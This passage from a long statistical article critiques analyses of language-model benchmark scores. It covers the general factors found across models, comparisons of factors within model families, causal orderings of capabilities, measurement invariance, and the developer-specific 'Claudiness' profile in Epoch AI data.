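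Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on the range of release dates. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that wide ranges of release dates help explain some high correlations for METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), even though current models differ on them.

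Including more years of models can raise the correlation between two skills even if they are unrelated among models released in the same year. Suppose that scores within a year have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the average on both benchmarks rises by 10 points each year. With two years of models, the overall correlation is 0.20. With six years, it is 0.74, about the same as Epoch AI's median. Skills are probably at least somewhat related among real models from the same year, but a correlation of 0.73 across several years does not prove it. The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is probably more reliable than either number, because the time trend raises both.

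Krakauer removed the trend directly by fitting a straight line against release date for each of five benchmarks and analysing the residuals of 19 models. Date explained between 47 per cent of the variance (on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic) and 72 per cent (on GPQA Diamond). The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with a mean of 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure comes from eight benchmarks. A first component of 90 per cent implies a mean of about 0.87 on these five, so the real fall was somewhat larger. Models that score well on one benchmark for their release date still tend to score well on the others, so general progress over time accounts for only part of the pattern.

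Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from April to September 2024, and 64 per cent among four later models. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising, for instance in reasoning models. He says the time trend cannot have caused it because each period is short.

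However, the first period covers 13 months and the second only six. Scores on MATH rose by about 34 points a year, so the trend adds roughly 37 points of spread to the first period and 17 to the second. This difference may explain part of the fall from 92 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI warns about this problem. As models approached the maximum score on older tests such as MMLU, the differences between them also became smaller and noisier, which tends to lower correlations.

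The samples are also too small to show that developers are specialising, though they may well be. The mean correlation fell from 0.90 in the first period to 0.73 in the second, but a single correlation of 0.73 from seven models has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.96. The first component's 64 per cent in the last period, which has only four models, is even weaker evidence. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component reached 64 per cent in one shuffle out of 20, and it would do so more often with four. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small for a statistical test.

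Subtracting the first component instead of the date trend makes seven of the ten correlations negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as further evidence of specialisation, with trade-offs between skills that the general factor had masked. But subtracting the component forces each model's residuals to cancel out, so a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks of similar spread, the average correlation would be about −0.25 however the skills were related. The differences between pairs still carry some information, but a negative value does not by itself indicate a trade-off. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80 after Krakauer subtracts the first component, but at +0.47 after subtracting only the date trend. Models that are unusually good at school arithmetic for their date therefore tend to be good at graduate-level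 science too, though the link is weaker than for other pairs.

None of these adjustments removes differences between developers. If a company consistently releases better models than its rivals at the same date, its models will have positive residuals on most benchmarks, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer's 39 models come from seven organisations, and the 19 with complete scores are too few to estimate the correlations reliably within each developer.

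## Comparing factors estimated one family at a time

The Open LLM Leaderboard, unlike Krakauer's table, has hundreds of fine-tunes of some base models, so an analyst can run a separate factor analysis in each of these families and compare the loadings. If the loadings agree, models in every family vary along the same capabilities, even if the families' averages differ. Otherwise, the pooled factor mixes several patterns and may not describe any family accurately.

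### Measuring agreement

The analyst applies the same method to the same benchmarks in every family, then compares the loadings for two families at a time. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ a_j b_j / √(Σ a_j² × Σ b_j²)

Here a_j and b_j are the loadings of benchmark j in the two families. The coefficient is 1 when one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other. Psychologists often interpret values from 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as the same factor. *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* calls such cut-offs mostly rules of thumb and warns that factors known to differ often pass significance tests.

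These cut-offs are too lenient for language models, because loadings that are all positive produce a high coefficient almost automatically. Suppose six benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in one family and the same loadings in reverse order in another. The benchmark with the highest loading in one family then has the lowest in the other, yet φ = 2.36 / 2.71 = 0.87. Matching the two sets of loadings at random gives 0.94 on average. Korth and Tucker, in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, used simulations to find what values arise by chance. An analyst can similarly estimate chance values by repeatedly shuffling the benchmark names in one family and recalculating φ.

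Shuffling the family labels shows how much the loadings would differ through sampling error alone. The analyst subtracts each family's mean from its members' scores, randomly reassigns the models to families of the same sizes, and repeats the whole analysis many times. If the loadings differ more between the real families than in nearly all the shuffles, the families probably do have different loadings. Subtracting the means first keeps differences between family averages, which no real family contains, out of the shuffled groups. Near-copies of a model should be reassigned together, since they are not independent.

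Comparing the subspaces that several components span is safer than comparing the components one by one, because two components with similar variances can blend or swap order from one family to the next. Three components of six benchmarks span a three-dimensional subspace of a six-dimensional space, and three principal angles describe how far apart two such subspaces are. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and the last is the angle between the two directions that remain.

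A simple distance is 1 minus the average cosine of the three angles. It is 0 for identical subspaces and 0.33 for subspaces that share two directions but are perpendicular in the third. It averages about 0.37 for randomly oriented subspaces.

### Eight base models on one leaderboard

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) compared subspaces using Open LLM Leaderboard data on 4,576 models and six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, IFEval and the hardest level of MATH.

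Jin and colleagues first had to work out which base model each leaderboard entry came from, because the leaderboard's column for this usually lists another fine-tune. They looked for a base model in the entry's name, then used its architecture and parameter count, and left the entry out if neither gave a confident match. This identified the base models of 3,360 entries, or 73 per cent. They required a strict match on parameter count for the Llama architecture, because many unrelated models use it. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are the same size, however, so parameter count does not distinguish their fine-tunes, and any mix-ups would make the two families look more alike.

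In the pooled data, the first three principal components account for 76, 15 and 6 per cent of the variance. The table shows the results for the eight most common base models. The last column gives the range of distances from each base model to the first five in the table, excluding its distance to itself. Jin and colleagues call this measure a cosine distance but do not give its formula.

| Base model | Variance on first component | Distance |
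|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 0.00–0.03 |
| Qwen2-7B | 87% | 0.00–0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63% | 0.02–0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 0.23–0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 0.31–0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% | 0.28–0.33 |

Five base models from two developers, Meta and Alibaba, have nearly the same three-component subspace. The other three models have clearly different subspaces, although those of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are only 0.05 apart. If the distance is 1 minus the average cosine, we would expect values around 0.33 for families that share two directions of variation and differ in the third. These values are also close to the average for random subspaces, so a shuffled-label baseline would be useful, but Jin and colleagues do not report one.

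A wider comparison of 20 base models suggests that models do not group by developer. Eleven, including Phi-3-14B and Llama-2-70B, are within 0.09 of each other. Another five (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B) are within 0.08 of each other. Qwen2-1.5B is much closer to Mistral-7B (0.04) than to the larger Qwen2-7B (0.32). Grouping models by upload date gives a split of similar size. The subspace for models uploaded in 2024 is almost identical to that for 2025, but both are 0.26 to 0.34 from those for 2022 and 2023.

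Jin and colleagues also found that pooling can make different families look alike. They sorted models into four pools by parameter count and amount of training text, and three of the pools had nearly identical subspaces, 0.02 apart. But the subspaces for the most common base models in different pools were 0.09 to 0.34 apart.

### Filling in missing scores

One way to test whether families differ is to hide some scores and try to predict them. Jin and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes, using either the whole leaderboard or only the other fine-tunes of that base model. The smaller data set generally gave better predictions. In one version of the test, they kept three benchmarks complete and hid half the scores on the other three, repeating this for all 20 possible choices of the complete benchmarks. Using only the Qwen2.5-14B family gave a lower average error in 19 of the 20 cases.

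The improvement depended on which benchmarks had missing scores. When IFEval and MATH were both complete, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. When either had missing scores, using the family alone reduced the typical error by 4 to 7 points, for example from 12.4 to 7.0. Family membership was therefore most useful for predicting instruction following and mathematics, the two scores that fine-tuning raises most.

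The better predictions could come from differences in the families' average scores, so they do not prove that the families have different loadings. Models built on the same base model have similar average scores, and the whole-leaderboard method had no separate average for each family. Subtracting each base model's mean before filling in the missing scores would show how much of the improvement remains.

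### What fine-tunes of one base model can show

Fine-tunes of one base model differ only in post-training, so similar subspaces mean that post-training moves scores in similar directions from different starting points. This similarity does not show whether more compute would produce the same pattern. Jin and colleagues estimate that, on average, fine-tuning raises IFEval scores by 13.9 points and MATH scores by 3.7 but lowers MMLU-Pro scores by 4.4, whereas larger models in a size series usually score higher on all three. They doubt that their fine-tuning estimates are truly causal, because people may choose a base model to suit the task they have in mind.

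Post-training can also change which tasks a model does well on without changing its average score. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two fine-tunes of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose BBH scores differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. One does better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction.

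Agreement on a three-dimensional subspace is also weaker evidence than agreement on one general factor. Suppose fine-tunes of one base model differ mostly in instruction following, and fine-tunes of another differ mostly in mathematics. The two families could still share the same three-dimensional subspace, with a distance of zero between them on that measure, even if their first components were perpendicular (a congruence of zero).

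Some agreement between families is almost built into these six benchmarks. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96 across the leaderboard, so the difference between them varies little. GPQA and MuSR have low scores and contribute little variance. If the same is true within each family, only three directions have much variance: IFEval, MATH, and what BBH and MMLU-Pro have in common. Families like this will have similar subspaces regardless of how those three skills correlate.

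The large first components should also be interpreted with caution. Jin and colleagues appear to have analysed raw scores, since they say that benchmarks with low scores have less influence on the components. If IFEval had a standard deviation of 20 points, the other five benchmarks had 5, and none of the six were correlated, the first component would be IFEval alone and would still account for 400 / 525 = 76 per cent of the variance. The published shares of 63 to 91 per cent could therefore reflect either a general factor or mostly one benchmark. Distinguishing the two requires a separate analysis of standardised scores for each family.

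### Scores near chance and narrow ranges

Two families can have the same underlying structure and still give different loadings if a test is too hard for one of them. For example, a family's fine-tunes might average 30 per cent on a test of 400 four-option multiple-choice questions, only 5 points above guessing. Each score would then have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about 2.3 points. If the models' true levels had a standard deviation of 2 points, only about 43 per cent of the variance in their scores would reflect true differences between them. A true correlation of 0.8 with an error-free measure would appear as 0.8 × √0.43, or about 0.53.

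This may explain some of the outliers. Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B are old or small models that do very poorly on the hardest MATH problems. Mistral-7B was in the main group on an earlier version of the leaderboard, which had easier benchmarks, and the structure of its fine-tunes is unlikely to have changed between the two versions. However, low scores cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B also have low MATH scores (about 11 per cent on average for instruction-tuned versions), and that family is in the main group on the newer leaderboard.

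A narrow range of scores weakens correlations even without measurement error. Suppose mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, so that mathematics explains 0.64 of the variance in coding and leaves 0.36 unexplained. Now keep only a band of models whose mathematics scores are half as spread out. The line relating the two scores stays the same, but the explained part falls to a quarter of its previous size, or 0.16. The unexplained part is still 0.36, so the new correlation is √(0.16 / 0.52) = 0.55. In general, if selection multiplies the standard deviation of one variable by u, the correlation becomes

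r_new = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter along it. A loading shrinks in the same way when a family's models cover a narrower range of the general factor. Fine-tunes of one base model often cover a narrower range than the whole leaderboard, so their loadings may be lower even if the relationship between the skills is the same. Comparing regression slopes, or loadings in the original score units, largely avoids this problem.

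Range restriction of this kind cannot change a correlation's sign, so it cannot explain the reversal between MATH and MuSR, although selecting models on both scores could. It might explain why, in the same data, Sha and Zhao found a weaker negative correlation above 35 billion parameters (−0.30) than between 14 and 35 billion (−0.68). They suggest that larger models have enough capacity to be good at both benchmarks, but the correlation would weaken by the same amount if the larger models' scores on one benchmark were about a third as spread out as those of the 14–35 billion group.

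### A proposed order of capabilities

Jin and colleagues also tried to find out whether some capabilities cause others. Their method, Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA), combines two equations:

x = G z

z = A_k z + e_k

The vector x contains a model's six benchmark scores, and z contains its three capabilities. G maps capabilities to scores and is the same for every base model. A_k describes how strongly one capability affects another among fine-tunes of base model k, and e_k contains the independent influences on each capability. The capabilities must be ordered so that each can depend only on earlier ones.

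HCA first runs independent component analysis on the scores of each base model's fine-tunes. This finds weighted sums of scores that are statistically independent, a stricter condition than being uncorrelated. The analysis works only if the influences are not normally distributed, because independent normal variables of equal variance remain independent when rotated.

The first capability in the order depends on no others, so one of the influences recovered in each family should be the same weighted sum of benchmarks, apart from its scale. HCA searches for that shared sum, removes its direction from the remaining influences, and searches for the next one. Independent component analysis returns influences in no particular order, so HCA tries every combination of orders across families. With three influences in each of four families, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and HCA keeps the one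 whose recovered influences are closest to independent.

The best result came from four of the five similar base models, excluding Qwen2-7B. The first capability mainly reflects BBH and MMLU-Pro scores, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general problem-solving. The second aligns best with IFEval, and the third is almost exactly the MATH score. The proposed order is therefore general problem-solving, then instruction following, then mathematics. The table gives the estimated effects.

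| Base model | General on instruction following | Instruction following on mathematics | General on mathematics, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

If these estimates are right, general problem-solving improves mathematics almost entirely through instruction following. The combined effect for Qwen2.5-7B is 2.00 × 0.59 − 0.20 = 0.98.

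### Problems with the causal reading

The causal interpretation requires that nothing else affects two capabilities at once within a family. This is doubtful for fine-tunes, because a skilled team may use good data for both instruction following and mathematics, which would raise both scores without either skill causing the other. The recovered influences should be independent, but the published covariances imply that the influences on instruction following and mathematics correlate at about 0.39 among Llama-3-8B fine-tunes.

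Even if all the assumptions hold, HCA can identify each capability only up to a mixture with the ones before it. Jin and colleagues choose the version that best matches a single benchmark. Subtracting 0.27 times the instruction-following capability from the mathematics capability in all four families would fit the data equally well. The effect of instruction following on mathematics would then be zero for Llama-3-8B and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B. This choice changes the size of each effect but not the difference between the two families.

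Another plausible explanation is that MATH requires answers in a particular format, so a model that follows instructions better may score higher without being any better at mathematics. HCA cannot separate a constant effect of this kind from a real improvement in mathematical skill. The capabilities also overlap, since the one named instruction following gives MATH a weight of 0.77, not far below the 0.93 for IFEval.

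An experiment by Jin and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They fine-tuned base models on IFEval prompts with answers written by GPT-4 and measured the changes in percentage points.

| Base model | Change in IFEval | Change in MATH | Change in BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | 0 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +5 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +3 | +2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +47 | −1 | −1 |

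The small gains for the two Qwen models support a link from instruction following to MATH scores in that family. Llama-3-8B shows no sign of such a link, though the estimated effects would predict a gain of roughly 10 points. For the Qwen models, they would predict gains of at least 10 points, at least twice what Jin and colleagues observed. Training on the benchmark's own prompts may also have taught the models its specific formats more than instruction following in general.

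There is less support for putting general problem-solving first in the proposed order. Fine-tuning on BBH barely raised BBH scores, so Jin and colleagues could not test experimentally how changing general problem-solving affects the other capabilities. When they added Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

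The order also depends on the benchmarks. On the older leaderboard, truthfulness came first, followed by general reasoning and mathematics. In a separate analysis of MMLU mathematics questions, college mathematics came before elementary and high-school mathematics. Jin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. It suggests that HCA can produce an order that does not match how skills build on each other.

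Poor fine-tunes may explain some of the positive links. Fine-tuning that damages a model can lower every score, which makes unrelated skills appear to rise and fall together. When Jin and colleagues removed models whose average score was below the original base model's, the effect of general problem-solving on instruction following among Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes fell from 1.70 to −0.18. HCA also fitted less well, probably because BBH and MMLU-Pro scores varied less among the remaining models. A within-family correlation can reflect the difference between successful and failed fine-tuning as much as any connection between skills, so analysts should report it with and without the failed fine-tunes.

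### Measurement invariance

Comparing families on a shared factor requires measurement invariance, which means that benchmarks relate to the underlying capability in the same way in every family. For benchmark j in family f, the factor model is

score = τ_jf + λ_jf × capability + error

The loading λ_jf is the number of points gained per unit of capability, and the intercept τ_jf is the expected score when capability is zero. Psychologists test invariance in increasingly strict steps.

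| Level | What is the same in every family | What a failure says about a family |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern (configural) | Which benchmarks load on which factors | A benchmark measures something else there, or is too hard to measure anything |
| Loadings (metric) | Points gained per unit of capability | The same gain in score represents a different gain in capability |
| Intercepts (scalar or strong) | Expected score at equal capability | The family has an advantage or disadvantage specific to that benchmark |

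The usual test of invariance is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst fits the model with separate loadings for each family, then again with equal loadings, and checks whether the fit becomes significantly worse. The analyst then repeats the check with equal intercepts to test the last level of invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models psychological tests designed for people, describes invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

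Equal loadings are enough to compare how capability varies within two families, because subtracting each family's mean removes its intercepts. Comparing the families' average capabilities also requires equal intercepts. Suppose coding scores rise by 10 points per unit of capability in both families, but family B scores 6 points higher than family A at equal capability. An estimate based on coding alone would then overstate B's capability relative to A's by 0.6 units.

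An intercept difference on one benchmark can reflect specialisation, but leaked questions or practice with the test's format can also cause one. If a family's advantage on each benchmark is proportional to that benchmark's loading, it looks the same in the data as higher capability. At least one benchmark must therefore be comparable across families to serve as a reference.

The observational scaling law and Sloth assume that families share their loadings. The five similar subspaces that Jin and colleagues found are compatible with this assumption, because families with the same subspace can share one set of loadings on three factors. The assumption is doubtful for some smaller models. Jin and colleagues fitted a line to predict the instruction-following capability from IFEval in the four base models, then applied it to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The predictions were less accurate than using that family's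 average (R² = −1.18).

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested intercepts question by question, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They looked for questions that models from some families answered correctly more often than equally capable models from other families, which psychologists call differential item functioning. To avoid testing models on questions selected from their own results, they divided the accounts that uploaded the models into two halves, chose questions using models from one half, and scored models from the other.

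They then kept the half of each benchmark's questions with the smallest family differences, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. Overall rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.90 to 0.95. But among models from different families, many pairs that had scored within one percentage point of each other changed order. The table compares these results with those from random selections of the same number of questions.

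| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed, questions with small family differences | Near-ties reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Only part of the effect depends on family. Near-ties between models of the same family also reversed more often than with random questions, by about 10 percentage points on the first four benchmarks. For models from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger.

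No family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks, so the questions that favour a family mostly offset those that disadvantage it. Zheng and Yang caution that some of the differences may reflect real skills that their adjustment for capability missed. Either way, a lead of less than one point between models from different families is weak evidence that one is better, even on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

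## Why families have different score profiles

Comparing scores can show that a family does unusually well on particular benchmarks, but it cannot explain why. Developers may pursue different abilities, so one company's models become better at operating a computer and another's at mathematics. They may also differ in how much they prepare their models for particular tests. A language model trained on thousands of questions in a benchmark's style may score higher without having more of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

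### Claudiness

Claude, Anthropic's line of models, has the best-documented profile. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. In 2025, when the index covered 39 benchmarks, Burnham analysed the underlying scores in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several reasoning settings, Burnham used its best score on each benchmark. Burnham filled each missing score by averaging the logit-transformed scores of the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight. The first principal component of the completed matrix explained about half the variance and had only positive weights, and Burnham interpreted it as general capability.

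The second component was much smaller, and parallel analysis put it at the borderline of significance. These are its seven largest weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
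| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first described models with high values on the component as good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said the component was simply Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's (two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4), and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, from the small GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. The component therefore contrasts two developers' models, and because its sign is arbitrary, it could equally be named after GPT.

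*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a one-number model of capability to much the same data, describes Claudiness as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. The published weights support that description only loosely. By squared weight, the four agentic benchmarks make up 54 per cent of the component, the two visual ones 20 per cent and FrontierMath Tier 4 only 7 per cent. These seven do not include SWE-bench Verified or Aider Polyglot, two widely used coding benchmarks.

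### How a difference between developers becomes a factor

As an earlier section showed, pooled data can have a general factor even if skills are unrelated within every family. A contrast such as Claudiness can arise in the same way. Suppose an analyst has removed the effect of general capability from scores on six benchmarks, three agentic and three mathematical. Half the models come from developer P and half from developer Q. P's models average 6 points above expectation on the agentic tests and 6 below on the mathematical ones, and Q's models do the reverse. Around those averages, every score varies independently with a standard deviation of 8 points.

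Each benchmark then has a variance of 6² + 8² = 100. Two agentic benchmarks have a covariance of 36, so they correlate at 0.36, while an agentic and a mathematical benchmark correlate at −0.36. These correlations come entirely from the difference between the developers, because the six scores are uncorrelated among P's models alone and among Q's alone. The first component of these residuals has weights of +0.41 on each agentic benchmark and −0.41 on each mathematical one, and accounts for 47 per cent of the variance, compared with 17 per cent if the scores were uncorrelated.

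Differences between developers' average profiles can create components, up to one fewer than the number of developers. The number of factors in a pooled analysis can therefore depend on how many developers are in the sample.

Filling in missing scores can strengthen the effect. Suppose half the scores in the example are missing, and the analyst replaces each with the average of five models from the same developer. These averages have a variance of only 64 / 5 = 12.8 around the developer's mean, so the typical variance within developers falls from 64 to 38.4. The correlation between two agentic benchmarks then rises from 0.36 to 0.48, and the first component's share rises from 47 to 57 per cent. Burnham's procedure used similar models regardless of developer, but if Claude models have similar scores, many of their nearest neighbours will be other Claude models.

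Epoch AI has released the data and code, so other researchers could repeat the analysis without Anthropic's models and then without OpenAI's. If the component disappears in both cases, it is only a contrast between these two companies. If it remains without Anthropic's models and another developer's models are at the agentic end, the trade-off between agentic and visual tasks is more general. Subtracting each developer's mean would show whether the component also distinguishes models from the same company.

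The imputation needs a separate check. A researcher could use a factor model that handles missing scores directly, or restrict the analysis to benchmarks with few missing scores. The random data in the parallel analysis should also have the same pattern of missing scores and go through the same imputation, because imputation can create correlations even in random numbers. This could easily change whether a borderline component counts as significant.

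### Newer models and separate indices

The models at both ends of the component date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found one dominant factor in a recent set of frontier models. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance, and parallel analysis kept no others. Its eigenvalue of 9.53 implies 12 benchmarks, which may be too few to reveal a contrast between agentic and visual tasks. The result does not support Claudiness as a second factor, but models from different developers could still differ on individual benchmarks.

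Epoch AI has since developed a more direct way to compare skills. The ECI gives each model m a capability C_m. It gives each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which measures how steeply scores rise with capability. The prediction for m on b is

predicted score = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

where σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the observational scaling law. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the mathematics and software engineering indices keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and estimate C_m again from the benchmarks in one domain. If a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, it does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160, and less well elsewhere.

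Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these indices and found that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, score higher on software engineering than their general index predicts. Their mathematics scores are lower than predicted, but that gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have mathematics indices within one point of their general index. The software engineering result is better evidence of a strength in coding than the Claudiness component is, because it comes from software engineering benchmarks.

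The gaps are relative in two ways. First, the general index includes each domain's benchmarks, so a model that is above it in one domain will usually be below it in another. Strength in coding and weakness in mathematics are therefore not independent findings, and a similar dependence affects the residuals that Krakauer obtained by subtracting the first component. Second, the gaps compare Claude with other models. If every developer's models improved faster at mathematics than at other skills, the mathematics index would still rise at the same overall pace as the general one.

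The scale could also affect the profiles. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these models are at opposite ends of the Claudiness component. If Epoch AI fixes these scores separately in every domain, neither model can show a gap between domains, and the other models' gaps will depend partly on the difference between those two models.

A family with an uneven profile can look weaker on one overall scale than it is in practice. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own domain. Epoch AI also reports that individual benchmarks' rank correlations with the index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, even though each benchmark helps determine the index.

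The domain indices use categories that Epoch AI chose in advance. They can cover only skills that the benchmarks test, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for a cybersecurity index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes building multidimensional versions that would instead find the axes from the scores. The simplest replaces the single term α_b C_m with a sum over several skills:

predicted score = σ(Σ_k α_bk C_mk − d_b)

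This is much the same form as Sloth's apart from the guessing term, with skill levels C_mk, loadings α_bk and a difficulty term d_b. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. With sparse data, very different sets of axes can fit almost equally well, and analysts need extra assumptions to choose among them.

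An analyst building a multi-axis capability index might assume that each new release in a family tends to improve on every axis. This assumption is often reasonable, and it helps estimate the capabilities of models with few scores, but it also raises the estimated correlations between axes within families. The resulting index is therefore not evidence that a developer's models improve at everything together.

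*ADELE technical blog* criticises extracting a few factors from scores and proposes defining a set of capabilities in advance instead. It argues that factor analyses use too narrow a set of benchmarks, mostly reasoning and mathematics in Burnham's case, and that one to three factors are inconsistent with the jagged abilities of language models. The concern about coverage is fair, though several coding and agentic benchmarks are among those with the largest weights in Burnham's two components. The argument from jaggedness is weaker. If every model is good at graduate-level science and poor at simple visual puzzles, all models are jagged compared with people, but one factor can still describe how they differ from each other.

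### Deep and contingent general factors

Burnham uses Claudiness to ask why a general factor exists. In what the post calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to build all the abilities required.

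To a first approximation, pooled scores look the same in both worlds. Whether within-family data can distinguish them depends on the kind of family:

| Models compared | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes from one recipe | All skills rise together | The same, if the training data covers all the skills |
| Successive releases from one developer | All skills rise together | Skills the developer works on rise, and others lag |
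| Variants of one base model, each trained for a different skill | Training for one skill also raises the others | Each variant improves mainly at its own skill |

Variants of one base model give the clearest test. Suppose a developer trains three copies of a model, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on law. In a deep world, all three copies would improve on all three subjects, while in a purely contingent world, each would gain 10 points on its own subject and nothing on the others. In the contingent case, the correlation between mathematics and coding across the three copies is −0.5, only because each copy received one kind of training and not because either skill harms the other. A negative within-family correlation can therefore reflect how a developer divided its effort, so changes from the base model's scores are more informative than the correlation.

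The fine-tuning experiment by Jin and colleagues, described earlier, comes close to this test. Training on instruction-following prompts raised IFEval scores a lot but hardly changed BBH scores. After further training on code, CodeLlama scored higher on coding but lower on MMLU. Both results favour the contingent account for fine-tuning and continued pretraining. A defender of the deep account could reply that these interventions were narrow, and that much larger training runs might raise an ability shared by all the tests.

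Successive releases give more ambiguous evidence. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond for 34 models that 10 labs released between 2024 and 2026. The pooled correlation was 0.72, and the slopes for individual labs differed by a factor of five, with Google's at 1.15. Differences in how much work labs put into software engineering and science could explain the different slopes. But the slopes are imprecise because there are only 3.4 models per lab on average, and they could be positive because each lab's models improved at both skills over time.

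Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent account because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but it is not decisive either, because training on that data might generalise well to other tasks.

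Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task they were not trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. New benchmarks may also get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make the well-known ones a biased sample. The answer matters for forecasting because, if the contingent account is right, broad progress can continue, but developers will have to pay for each improvement separately.

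### Training on the test task

The idea that families differ in preparation comes from *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*, a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt. They argued that models differ in how much test-like data they were trained on, and that this distorts comparisons, rankings and scaling laws. This can happen even when no benchmark questions leak, because a developer can train on thousands of other multiple-choice science questions.

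Outsiders rarely know how much of this training a model has had. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) therefore fine-tuned every model on the same training questions for each benchmark, then tested it on separate questions. They used 61 open models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), none larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. This produced 61 × 24 = 1,464 fine-tuned models.

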